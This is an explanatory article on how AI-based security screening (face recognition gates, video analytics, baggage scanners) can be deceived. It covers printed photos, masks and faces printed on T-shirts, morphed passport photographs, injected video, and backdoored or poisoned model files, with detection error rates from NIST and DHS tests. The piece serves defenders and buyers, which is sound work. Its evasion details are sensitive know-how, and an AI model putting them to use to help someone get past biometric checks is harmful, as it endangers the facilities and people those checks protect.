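# Attacks on AI-based security screening: how face recognition, video analytics and automated scanners are deceived, and what they add to a facility's attack surface

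## How AI-based screening works and where it can be attacked

AI-based security screening uses machine learning to check people and their belongings at airports, borders, power plants and offices. Face recognition compares a camera image with stored images of known people. Video analytics searches camera feeds for events, such as a person between two security fences. Automated scanners mark possible weapons or other prohibited items in images of bags and bodies. In all three, a sensor produces data, a trained model turns the data into a score, and a rule turns the score into an action, such as opening a gate or calling a guard. Each step adds to the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to influence, enter or read the system.

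AI-based screening is well past the trial stage. Biometric systems and video analytics have relied on machine learning for many years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security* (2025), guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition, gives aircraft boarding and access control as examples of automated use, where people seldom step in, in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat*, a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) list biometric access control, automated checkpoint screening and autonomous patrols among current and potential uses at nuclear sites. In the trade press, Burt (2026) names US Customs and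 Border Protection and UK airports among those expanding face recognition at borders, in *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all*.

### Face recognition

In a face recognition system, a detector first draws a box around the face. Software then aligns the face by locating a few landmarks and rotating and scaling the image until they sit in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how to train recognition networks, used five landmarks and produced a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in ArcFace), and is trained so that embeddings of the same person lie close together.

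The meaning of each of the 512 numbers comes from training, not from an engineer's choice. During training, the network learns to sort photographs by identity. One of ArcFace's training sets held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each person has a reference direction in the embedding space, and training reduces the angle between that direction and the embeddings of the person's photographs. The angle starts near 90 degrees, as expected by chance, and ends near 30. ArcFace's contribution was to add a fixed margin to that angle during training, which makes the network pull each person's images together more tightly than correct sorting alone would require.

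After training, Deng and colleagues discard the layer that holds the identities and keep only the part that produces embeddings. A site can therefore add a new employee without retraining the network. Enrolment, the step at which a person's reference image enters the system, just stores one more embedding, called the template. For the same reason, any number of sites can use the same network, and they then share its weaknesses.

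To compare a new image with a template, the system measures the angle between the two embeddings *a* and *b*. The usual score is the cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the embeddings' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. For example, the toy embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which both have length 1, score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and those at right angles score 0. If the score reaches the match threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person.

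The threshold is a policy choice that NIST assigns to the system's owner. Raising it lowers the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, but also turns away more genuine users. Owners can easily misread scores because developers use different scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns that no score is a probability of a match. Thresholds often depend on the software version, so keeping the old threshold after an update may change the FMR.

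Even ordinary face recognition products make few errors when nobody is trying to deceive them. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade report from March 2026, describes a field of more than 350 algorithms in NIST's one-to-one test. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. Marcel (2025), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, a lecture from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, defines the false match rate over "zero-effort" impostors, who show their own face without trying to look like anyone else. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often someone holding up a photograph would be accepted. Detectors of such attacks have their own error rates, which are APCER, the share of attacks that a detector passes as genuine, and BPCER, the share of genuine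 presentations that it flags as attacks.

### One face against one, or against thousands

A passport gate typically makes a one-to-one check: it compares the traveller with the photograph in the passport. A door that opens to a face alone has to run a one-to-many search through everyone enrolled, and here small error rates add up. Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, derives the effect in a few lines. A stranger escapes a false match in one comparison with probability 1 − FMR. To escape in a search of N people, that has to happen N times. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

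1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the person at the camera is not among the 10,000 people in the database, the chance of no false match is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. The search therefore returns at least one false match about 63% of the time. At a false match rate of one in a million, this falls to about 1%.

An attacker may not care whose identity opens the door. For that case, *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) calculates a "critical population size", the largest database that still meets a given level of security. The simple formula can also be worked backwards to estimate this size. To keep one stranger's chance of a false match below 1%, an owner can enrol about 100 people at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, or about 10,000 people at 1 in a million. If ten strangers try the 100-person door, the chance that at least one is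 falsely matched is nearly 10%.

Real systems can do better or worse than this arithmetic predicts. Most search algorithms work as a series of one-to-one comparisons, but NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* notes that a significant minority do not, and some adjust their scores so that the false alarm rate stays flat as the database grows. False match rates also differ between demographic groups. In one result from NIST's demographic test, false alarms were about 200 times as frequent for East Asian women as for East European women, though elsewhere in the same table the gap stays within a factor of three. The test database held about three times as many East Asian women, which can explain only a small part of the 200-fold gap. To estimate an impostor's odds, a buyer therefore needs the rate for people who resemble the site's own staff. Blur or low resolution in the searched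 image can also raise false matches considerably, which is a problem for anyone comparing surveillance footage with passport-style photographs.

The type of error that helps an attacker depends on who is in the database. At a boarding gate, the database holds people who may pass, so a false match helps the attacker. NIST gives the example of a stowaway who matches any passenger and travels without a ticket. A watchlist holds people who should be stopped, so the attacker benefits from a missed match. NIST's example is a visa applicant who was refused once and tries again under another name. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, which makes the stowaway's task harder and the visa applicant's easier.

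### Video analytics

A face gate can decide from one image, but a fence camera produces many images a second and the guard wants alerts about events, so the software has to connect its detections over time. The dominant design for this is tracking-by-detection. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim et al., 2026) surveys and tests this design part by part.

On every frame an object detector draws boxes around the things it was trained to find, each with a confidence score, and the basic tracker drops boxes below a set confidence. A motion model then predicts where each object from earlier frames should be by now, usually on the assumption that it keeps moving at the same velocity. To decide which new box continues which track, the tracker measures how far the predicted and detected boxes overlap:

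IoU = area of overlap / area covered by the two boxes together

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes offset by half their width share half a box and together cover one and a half, so their IoU is one third. An assignment algorithm finds the best overall pairing of new detections with existing tracks, subject to a matching threshold. Some trackers also use an appearance embedding, similar to a face embedding, which helps keep tracks separate when people who look different cross paths.

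The tracker uses two counters to steady its results. A new track stays provisional until it has lasted a minimum number of frames, which filters out one-off false detections. A track that loses its object is kept for a set number of frames, so a person who walks behind a pillar keeps the same identity when they reappear. An attacker therefore gains very little from one missed frame. But trackers often require more confidence to start a track than to continue one. A person who gets a low detection score from the moment they enter the picture may never get a track, even though the same score would have been enough to continue an existing one. A test that starts with the subject already in plain view will overstate how well such a system performs.

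The last step in the chain is an alert rule, which can be very simple. The UK Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes a video library for testing these products. Its alarm events include a vehicle parked in a defined zone for more than 60 seconds, an unattended bag on an underground platform and a person in the "sterile zone" between two fences. A timed rule depends on the tracker, so if a track breaks and a new one begins, the timer may restart. When scoring products, the Home Office gave false alarms more weight if the system alerts an operator in real time than if it only triggers a recording for later review.

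Sites use the same cameras for several jobs. UK police guidance on ProtectUK describes using them to detect intrusions through video analytics, verify alarms from separate perimeter sensors, and follow an intruder who has got in. CPNI (2017), guidance from NPSA's predecessor, lists operators, alarm triggers and video analytics as three ways to monitor cameras in real time. If a site relies only on video analytics to monitor its cameras, a person the detector misses may also be missed when the cameras are used to verify a fence alarm.

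### Automated scanners

A baggage scanner sends X-rays through the bag, and detectors on the far side record how much the contents absorb. Many machines measure at two energies, which lets the software separate organic material from metal and colour the picture accordingly. Computed tomography scanners combine views from many angles into a three-dimensional image. A walk-through metal detector senses disturbances in a magnetic field, and a body scanner builds an image from millimetre waves reflected by skin and objects.

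An object detector then works much as it does in video. It labels regions of the image with a category and a confidence score, and regions that score above a threshold trigger alarms. There is usually no tracker, because each bag or person is scanned only once. A human operator replaces the alert rule and clears the item, looks again or orders a hand search.

The protection an operator adds depends on which images they see. An operator who views every image, with the software only adding marks, may still notice what the detector missed, but if they view only flagged images, nobody checks the ones the detector wrongly cleared. The first arrangement can gradually become like the second without anyone deciding to change it. NPSA warns that staff may trust a tool too much when it performs consistently well, and may lose the skills to work without it.

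### The map of attack points

Researchers identified the weak points of biometric systems long before deep learning. Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), working at IBM, discussed the "security holes" in these systems in *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics*. A year later, *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002) listed eleven points of attack. The version in common use has eight, and Marcel still teaches from it. The table follows these eight along the face recognition chain and adds two that come with machine learning, the training data and the model file. The right-hand column gives the nearest counterpart in video analytics and scanners.

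| Point | What an attacker does in face recognition | Counterpart in video or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Shows a photograph, a mask or an altered appearance | Alters how a person or object appears to the sensor |
| Link from sensor to feature extractor | Replays or inserts false images | Inserts a false video feed or scan |
| Feature extractor | Replaces the program that computes embeddings | Replaces the object detector |
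| Link from extractor to comparison | Swaps the embedding in transit | Changes boxes or scores in transit |
| Comparison | Forces scores up or down | Tampers with tracking or thresholds |
| Template database | Adds, changes, deletes or copies templates | Changes alert zones or item categories |
| Link from database to comparison | Alters a template on its way | Alters those settings on their way |
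| Decision | Overrides the result | Suppresses an alert or clears a flagged bag |
| Training data | Plants examples that shape the model | Does the same |
| Model file | Edits or exchanges the trained network | Does the same |

An attack at the sensor is called a presentation attack, and bypassing the camera to feed false images into the system is called an injection attack. Presentation attack detection, or liveness detection, checks whether a live, genuine face is in front of the sensor.

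Bolle and colleagues rightly list enrolment separately. It runs through much the same chain as recognition, so the same tricks work there, but a false template can let an attacker in every day until somebody finds it, whereas fooling a gate once gives a single entry. They conclude that enrolment needs trusted supervision and stronger protection than everyday recognition. They also count the application behind the biometric system, such as the software that releases the door, as a point of attack. Some of the attacks they list bypass the recognition step, as when an operator with override rights colludes with an intruder or an intruder slips in alongside a legitimate user.

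The 2002 list does not fully cover attacks on the model file, although it includes a Trojan horse (malicious code hidden in a legitimate program) in the feature extractor. The two main networks in ArcFace take up 160 and 250 megabytes, nearly all of it numbers that training produced. A reviewer can look for malicious instructions by reading a program line by line, but nobody can read those numbers that way. They can contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, even if none of the code is suspicious.

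Attackers can also compromise a network before any customer installs it, by corrupting the data from which a model or template is built. This is called data poisoning. Deng and colleagues cleaned their set of 5.8 million images semi-automatically, and probably no one could check every image by eye at that scale. NPSA also notes that AI tools need human access for development, configuration, maintenance and decommissioning, so the integrity of the system depends on everyone who has had that access.

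Machine learning also changes the attacks possible at the sensor. An attacker can optimise a pattern to deceive the neural network. This pattern, called an adversarial example, need not look like another person to a guard beside the camera.

### Kinds of attacker

An attacker may aim for impersonation (being taken for another person), evasion (not being recognised, detected or flagged) or disruption of the system. A mask can serve either of the first two aims, depending on whether it copies an employee's face or only hides the wearer's. Defenders easily overlook disruption because nobody gains entry. Bolle and colleagues describe a system that turns away a genuine user because someone has tampered with the stored template. A flood of false alarms could do similar damage if staff respond by switching the system off.

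Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker sees at most the output, which may be a score or only whether the gate opens. Visible scores help such an attacker a great deal. In the "hill climbing" attack that Bolle and colleagues describe, an intruder feeds data directly into the comparison and improves it step by step until it matches. Marcel notes that attacks on the sensor require no knowledge of how the system works inside, so keeping the model secret does little to protect against a printed photograph.

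An attacker's access determines which of the points in the table they can reach. A passer-by can reach little beyond the sensor. An enrolled user also has a valid template, knows the site's routines and may have a say in which photograph goes on file. A network intruder may reach the links, the database and the decision. A supplier can alter the training data and the model file before the equipment arrives. Insiders deserve particular attention at high-security sites. Baweja and colleagues quote a finding that insiders committed or helped with virtually all nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known.

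An attacker can have white-box knowledge of a recogniser without access to the site's network. Deng and colleagues published their trained models along with the code, so if a site runs one of those models, a passer-by who has downloaded a copy has that knowledge.

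## Photographs, screens and masks shown to the camera

A face recognition network accepts a good photograph of an employee because its training does not penalise it for doing so. The network is trained to sort images by identity, and a picture of a printed face has the same identity as the face itself. It also learns to ignore lighting, blur and camera noise, which vary between photographs of one person, and it ignores ink dots and screen glare in much the same way.

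George and Marcel, in *The Invisible Threat*, tested two research networks and one commercial product, setting each match threshold for a false match rate of 0.1%. All three systems told real people apart without error in a preliminary check, but they accepted 80 to 86% of attacks with printed photographs, replayed videos and masks. This figure, the attack match rate, is the share of attacks in which the system matches the artefact to the person it depicts.

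More accurate face recognition is, if anything, more vulnerable to prints and replays. A system that can match an employee in bad light to a five-year-old badge photo can also match a print of that photo. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier comparison in which three deep networks accepted between 93% and nearly 100% of such attacks. An older statistical method accepted only 36%, but it also rejected many genuine users.

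Presentation attack detection (PAD) therefore has to be a separate step, and an attacker has to get past both. If the two steps err independently, the chance of success in one attempt is

P(success) = APCER × attack match rate

where APCER is the share of attacks that the detector passes as genuine. With an APCER of 2% and an attack match rate of 99%, the product is just under 2%. The matcher contributes almost nothing, and nearly all the protection comes from PAD.

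### One threshold, two error rates

A PAD system scores how genuine each presentation looks, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A stricter threshold lowers APCER but raises BPCER, the share of genuine presentations flagged as attacks.

Suppose five genuine users score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and five attacks score 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. With the threshold at 0.50, every genuine user passes (a BPCER of 0%), but so does one attack (an APCER of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.65 stops that attack but also flags the user who scored 0.55, so the BPCER becomes 20% and the APCER 0%. At 0.58, both rates are 20%. Researchers call this shared value the equal error rate and use it to compare detectors with a single number, although few sites would want to use that threshold.

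Which error to limit depends on how the system is used. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, NIST's test of PAD software, report results with each error rate fixed in turn. For automated border gates, where attacks are rare and queues must be kept short, they suggest fixing BPCER at 1% and measuring how many attacks get through. For access to bank accounts, they suggest fixing APCER at 1% and measuring how many customers the system inconveniences.

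Alarms are also hard to take seriously when attacks are rare. At a BPCER of 1%, a gate that handles 10,000 honest travellers in a day flags about 100 of them. If the detector also catches one attacker that day, roughly one alarm in 101 is real. A guard who deals with that many false alarms may well become quicker to wave people through.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 2% chance, ten independent attempts succeed at least once about 18% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same print in front of the same camera tends to get similar scores. Limiting retries makes a chance success less likely, but it does little against an artefact that the detector consistently classifies as a real face.

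### What the detectors measure, and what they miss

The oldest cue is texture. Prints have ink dots and a restricted range of colours, and a screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera sensor's grid, producing faint bands called moiré. A classic technique, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with its neighbours, records "brighter" or "darker" as ones and zeros, and counts how often each string of digits occurs. A classifier then learns which counts go with skin. Frequency methods look for similar traces by splitting the image into coarse and fine detail, which makes a regular grid stand out. Neural networks have largely replaced these hand-made features, according to the overview in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025).

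The texture in an image depends on the camera as much as on the artefact. In *Custom silicone Face Masks*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues used three phones to photograph eight masks and the people they depicted. A detector based on local binary patterns made no errors when trained and tested on images from the same phone. On images from other phones, its equal error rate rose to between 25 and 41%. Distance also reduces accuracy. *Surveillance Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge* (2023) notes that methods that work well at short range perform significantly worse on surveillance cameras, because they rely on good image quality.

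Motion is the next cue, because a photograph held in the hand moves as a single sheet, while a live face blinks and shifts. Some methods also estimate the pulse from tiny colour changes in the skin as blood flows through it. Both checks need video, so a system that receives one still image cannot use them. At a resting rate of about one beat a second, a two-second selfie clip contains only two beats from which to estimate the pulse. A video replayed on a screen also reproduces the person's natural movement, so checking movement alone is a poor defence against this attack.

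Depth sensors can detect prints and screens, which are flat, but not masks, which have the three-dimensional shape of a face. Thermal cameras can help with masks because a mask usually looks cooler than skin. Ramachandra and colleagues cite an earlier detector that used the average heat of the face and reached an equal error rate of 7.5%, but they doubt its robustness because a mask can warm up considerably while someone wears it.

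Materials that look alike to the eye may reflect infrared light differently, and near-infrared cameras exploit this. In their images, ordinary screens go dark and many prints fade. When George and Marcel compared near-infrared images with ordinary enrolment photographs, the share of accepted attacks fell from 80–86% to 16–32%, but one kind of printed photograph still matched 97–100% of the time. They also ran the commercial product's PAD module on the infrared images. It stopped every replay and most kinds of print, but it missed 98% of attacks using the one difficult kind and flagged 30% of genuine users. A buyer who tested that camera only with a tablet would not have discovered its weakness to that print.

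The remaining approach is challenge and response, also called active PAD. The system asks the user to blink or turn their head, or changes the light and checks how the face reflects it. A photograph can't blink or turn its head, and a recorded video works only if it happens to contain the right movement, so the request should be unpredictable. Someone wearing a mask, however, can turn their head when asked. All these checks also assume that the picture came from the camera, which isn't true when an attacker injects video.

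### NIST's 2023 test

NIST's evaluation is still a useful reference because it was large and developers never saw the test images. In early 2023 Ngan and colleagues ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. They tested only passive software, which judges an existing image without special sensors or asking the user to do anything. All 82 algorithms had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 also had one for detecting evasion.

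The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when BPCER was 1%. In each row, both tasks used the same number of still images. NIST did not publish the names of the attacks that most developers handled badly.

| Attack | Missed, impersonation task | Missed, evasion task |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or replayed photo, frame and hands usually visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in so that frame and hands are out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
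| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

The second row suggests that the algorithms succeeded in the first partly by recognising hands and the edges of a tablet. Errors rose for every algorithm, steeply for some, once these were out of view. A camera set up to crop tightly to the face before passing the image on therefore discards some of the best evidence of an attack.

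For undisclosed type 4, the best evasion algorithm missed 62% of attacks, while the best impersonation algorithm missed 13%. Fewer evasion algorithms were tested, which may explain part of the gap, but Ngan and colleagues also found differences between the two functions of the same product. They take this as evidence that developers tune each function to particular attacks. A site that runs a staff door and a watchlist should therefore ask for both sets of results. To miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, the best evasion algorithm had to be set so strictly that it also flagged 19% of genuine users.

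The table overstates how well any single product would do, because different algorithms performed best in different rows and NIST could identify them only after the test. The zero miss rate for silicone masks also rests on 207 images. These are repeated pictures of a few masks, so they are not fully independent. Even if they were, no misses in 207 images would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.4%.

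Ngan and colleagues combined products by adding up the scores that four of the more accurate algorithms gave each image. The sum beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack and on most evasion attacks, presumably because the four made their mistakes on different images. Using video instead of a still image also reduced errors for a number of algorithms, though by widely varying amounts.

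### Trials with live users

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run two trials at a test facility in Maryland, with volunteers and real artefacts. The trials covered remote identity checks, in which people take a selfie with a phone, so the results don't transfer directly to a gate with its own lighting and sensors. The trials are still the closest recent thing to an independent comparison of commercial products.

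The first trial took place in 2024 and covered six active and 15 passive systems, 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. On screens and printouts, the median error was 2% but the worst system's was 88%, so knowing that a product has PAD tells a buyer very little about how well it works.

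Active checks often rejected genuine users in that trial. The median active system accepted them 85% of the time and the worst only 41%, while the median passive system made no such errors. Active systems rejected 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, so a plant with an older workforce would see more staff wrongly rejected at each shift change.

DHS ran the second trial in 2025 with six active and 12 passive systems. The announced attacks included high-resolution photographs, displays and face masks, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. The results came out in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems flagged few enough genuine users to meet the BPCER requirement, but only one met the minimum requirement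 for stopping attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took about 2.3 seconds.

Three of the six active systems met the attack requirement. One missed no attacks but flagged 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. Another, from Idemia Public Security, met every minimum requirement. It missed 3.3% of attacks, flagged 4.8% of genuine users and took an average of 23 seconds per check. That delay may be tolerable for opening a bank account, but at a turnstile that admits 500 people before a shift, it would add up to more than three hours of checking.

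Most of the passive systems thus let honest people through but failed to stop enough attackers. Commercial pressure may explain some of this. Customers notice every false rejection but may never notice a missed attack, so vendors have a reason to set a lenient threshold.

Conditions at the site can also increase the share of genuine users flagged as attacks (BPCER). Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 volunteers, using three phones and no attacks. The vendors had set their products to a BPCER of 1%. In office light with staff guiding the capture, seven of the nine stayed below 3% on every phone. When an app took the picture automatically, four stayed below 3%. In dim light only one did, and another system that had made no errors in the office flagged 66%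 of users on one of the phones.

On average across products, dim light multiplied the odds of flagging a genuine user by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. For a system that otherwise flags 1.4% of genuine users, the statistical model predicts 5.4% in dim light. If an owner gets complaints about a dark entrance, improving the lighting is better than lowering the PAD threshold, which lets more attacks through at all hours.

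### Masks

A mask resembles a person less closely than a photograph does, and matchers reject some masks. In 2019, Ramachandra and colleagues tested their eight custom silicone masks, which cost about $4,000 each, against two widely deployed commercial matchers. With the threshold set for a false accept rate of 0.1%, the matchers accepted 3 to 28% of mask images as the person depicted. At 0.01%, they accepted no mask images and still rejected no genuine users.

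A stricter match threshold is therefore an easy and useful defence against imperfect likenesses. The test does not guarantee that it will work, because the masks sat on stands with artificial eyes and nobody wore them. George and Marcel, using other masks and matchers, found that 50 to 67% of mask attacks succeeded in visible light at a nominal false match rate of 0.1%.

In November 2025, Manasa and colleagues studied a cheaper mask, made of stretchable nylon printed with the victim's face. They recorded 51,218 attack images of 28 such masks on people and mannequins, along with 3,760 genuine images of 100 people. They tested five published PAD methods, none trained on such masks. Each method had four versions, trained on different combinations of public datasets, and the results are averages over the four.

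For masks worn over the face, equal error rates ranged from 1.95% to 17.41%. The two best methods stayed below 4%, better than one might expect for an unfamiliar artefact. Manasa and colleagues suggest that the stretched fabric blurs the face and removes fine detail in a consistent way that detectors can pick up.

The method with the worst average had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points over the four versions, larger than the average itself, so it worked well or failed badly depending on which public datasets it was trained on. The ranking also changed with how the masks were presented. When set to catch 95% of attacks, the method that did best on worn masks flagged 2% of genuine users, but an average of 29% when the masks were on mannequins. A vendor's statement that its product uses a leading published method is therefore weak evidence without details of how the product was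 trained.

Manasa and colleagues measured the chance that a detector notices a nylon mask, which is the first step in the formula above. They did not measure the second step, how often a matcher would accept the wearer as the person printed on the mask.

### Faces on T-shirts

Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues tested whether face recognition systems detect and match faces printed on T-shirts. They printed 100 computer-generated faces on shirts, had eight people wear the shirts in various poses, and collected 1,608 attack images. Face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time. The researchers then cropped out these faces and compared them with reference images, using ArcFace and a commercial matcher.

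At a false match rate of 0.1%, the matchers accepted 92.7 to 99.6% of the printed faces. Acceptance was highest when the reference photograph was the same image as the one on the shirt, as it would be if an attacker had copied it from a stolen passport, and lower when the attacker had a different picture of the victim. The commercial matcher was the more vulnerable of the two, consistent with the earlier finding about accurate recognisers.

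These percentages assume that the system has selected the face on the shirt, not the wearer's own. In ordinary poses the face detectors found both, and a gate that denies entry when it detects two faces would stop the attack. To avoid this, the attacker has to hide their own face, which any guard within sight ought to notice, so unattended doors are the more plausible target.

PAD detected the shirts poorly. Two existing detectors, trained on ten other kinds of attack, had equal error rates of 24 to 26%. If set to miss only 5% of the shirts, they would have flagged well over half of genuine users. Depth information didn't improve the detector that could use it. A simpler method, which measured how much the depth varies between 468 points on the face, had an equal error rate of 16%. A shirt curves with the body, so the depth of a face printed on it is closer to that of a real face than it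 would be on a sheet of paper. The best result was 12.5%, from combining the depth measure with a model trained only on genuine faces.

Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* by running a person detector alongside the face detector and comparing the top of the lowest face with the top of the body. A real face starts near the top of the body, while a face on a shirt starts well below it. This measurement alone separated all the attacks from all 152 genuine presentations.

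The check would be easy to add at any site whose camera sees the head and torso. Its perfect score comes from tests in one bright room with a white wall and a single person in view. It also wouldn't detect a printed face held in front of the real one, so the researchers propose it as an addition to conventional PAD. As with the visible frames in NIST's test, the useful evidence was outside the face, in the part of the image that most systems crop out before PAD begins.

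### Why new artefacts get through

A detector trained on genuine faces and known attacks learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. That may be a real difference between skin and paper, or it may be the edge of a tablet, the phone that took the pictures or the lighting where the researchers recorded the attacks. The detector can mistake a new artefact without these traces for a genuine face. More training examples of old attacks don't necessarily help, because attackers can keep making new kinds of artefact.

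One response is to train a detector on genuine faces alone and have it flag anything unusual. In the T-shirt study, this kind of anomaly detection had an equal error rate of 21.7%, somewhat lower than the rates for the two detectors trained on other attacks. However, it can wrongly flag genuine users who look unusual, for instance in poor light.

Error rates in research tests have fallen quickly. When methods are trained on two public datasets and tested on two others, *CPG-PAD* (2026) reaches an average error (the mean of the miss rate and the false alarm rate) of 2.5%, against 20 to 26% for methods from 2020 to 2023. However, such tests mainly vary the cameras and surroundings, and the attacks are largely familiar prints and replays.

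A harder test leaves one type of attack out of training and then measures the detector's error on that type alone. On a dataset with 14 types, *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports a mean error of 3.36%, with considerable variation between types. An attacker needs only one type that works, so a low mean gives a defender limited assurance. If 13 types had an error of 1% each and the fourteenth had an error of 34%, the mean would be the same.

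Combining several sensors works better than using one. *FMA-Net* (2026), which combines different kinds of camera, has errors of 0.4% or less on several types of mask and on prints that it never saw in training. It is relatively weak in that test against replayed video, which is one of the oldest attacks but can still be new to a detector if its training data did not include it.

The gap between these figures and the DHS trial, where one in 12 passive products met the attack requirement, probably has several causes. Research methods take time to reach products, and DHS used people and artefacts that no developer had seen. Howard and colleagues also point out that vendors can train on the public datasets, which makes good results on them less informative. In a purchasing decision, the miss rate on the worst attack in a test with unseen artefacts deserves more weight than any average from a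 public benchmark.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

These error rates don't measure how many people actually try such attacks, but border authorities do plan for them. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues cite guidance from Frontex, the EU's border agency, and from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that names printed T-shirts as a potential means of attack. Both agencies help to specify automated gates, and they are warning of a possible attack, not reporting an incident.

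Successful attacks are hard to count because a gate that accepts a photograph logs an ordinary entry by the employee pictured. The clearest trace would be a conflict with another record, such as the same employee badging in at another site. An owner could also run a newer spoof detector over old camera images, if the site has kept them uncropped.

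## Passport photographs blended from two faces

A morph is a photograph blended from two people's faces that can match both. If a passport office accepts one, two people can use the same passport. Each passes presentation attack detection, because the face in front of the camera is their own and the false image is in the passport.

Only the photograph in the passport is false, so inspecting the paper or the chip turns up nothing. Ngan and Grother (2025) call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide for agencies. The error happened at enrolment, when the office accepted a photograph the applicant had supplied. A site that lets new employees upload their own badge photographs runs the same risk.

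### Why one photograph matches two people

Embeddings of unrelated people lie at about 90 degrees to each other. In two dimensions, person A can be (1, 0) and person B (0, 1), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0. A photograph that combines their features tends to produce an embedding somewhere between the two. If it lies exactly halfway, the morph M is (0.71, 0.71), and the scores are

A · B = 0, A · M = 0.71, B · M = 0.71

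With a match threshold of 0.5, the system tells A and B apart but matches the morph to both. If A and B look alike, the morph is even closer to each of them. When A and B are 70 degrees apart, they still score only 0.34 against each other, while the morph scores 0.82 against both.

Raising the threshold to stop morphs can also make the gate reject genuine passports, because photographs of one person vary. Suppose today's live image of A lies 30 degrees from her usual direction, for reasons unrelated to B. Its score against the morph is cos 30° × cos 45°, or 0.61, so a threshold of 0.65 would stop the morph. But if A's genuine passport photograph is nine years old and lies 50 degrees from her usual direction for other, unrelated reasons, the live image scores cos 30° × cos 50°, or 0.56, against it, and the gate would reject her genuine passport too.

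Real scores behave in much the same way, with morph scores falling between those of genuine pairs and those of strangers (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022, *FRVT MORPH*). For another 2022 study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, the same researchers paired people by sex, birthplace and age, without measuring how alike their faces were, and blended each pair automatically. Of 40,799 morphs, 52% matched both people on every algorithm used to check them, at a false match rate of 0.1%.

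### From a paper to real passports

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced an attack in which a wanted criminal flies abroad on a friend's passport. The friend, who has a clean record, applies for the passport with a morph, a photograph that blends their two faces. According to the University of Bologna's *Face Morphing* page, the paper was the first to demonstrate that morphs deceive automatic face recognition.

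In 2018 a member of a German activist group obtained an authentic German passport using a photograph blended from two faces. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka note in *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms* that one of the faces was that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

The largest confirmed series of cases comes from Slovenia. In September 2021, Slovenian police reported more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in 12 months, according to Busch (2022), in *Morphing Attack Detection*. An official from Slovenia's interior ministry later said that the passport holders had paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros and were seeking refugee status in Canada. Several passengers on one flight had passed through automated gates before a Polish border guard caught one of them, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges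 in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022).

Agencies elsewhere have found few morphs. iMARS, an EU research project on document fraud, surveyed 20 agencies from 19 countries. About half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. Some had recorded more than a hundred cases of other image manipulation. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes suspected morphs among photographs sent through a government travel app in Australia, but his department could not confirm them.

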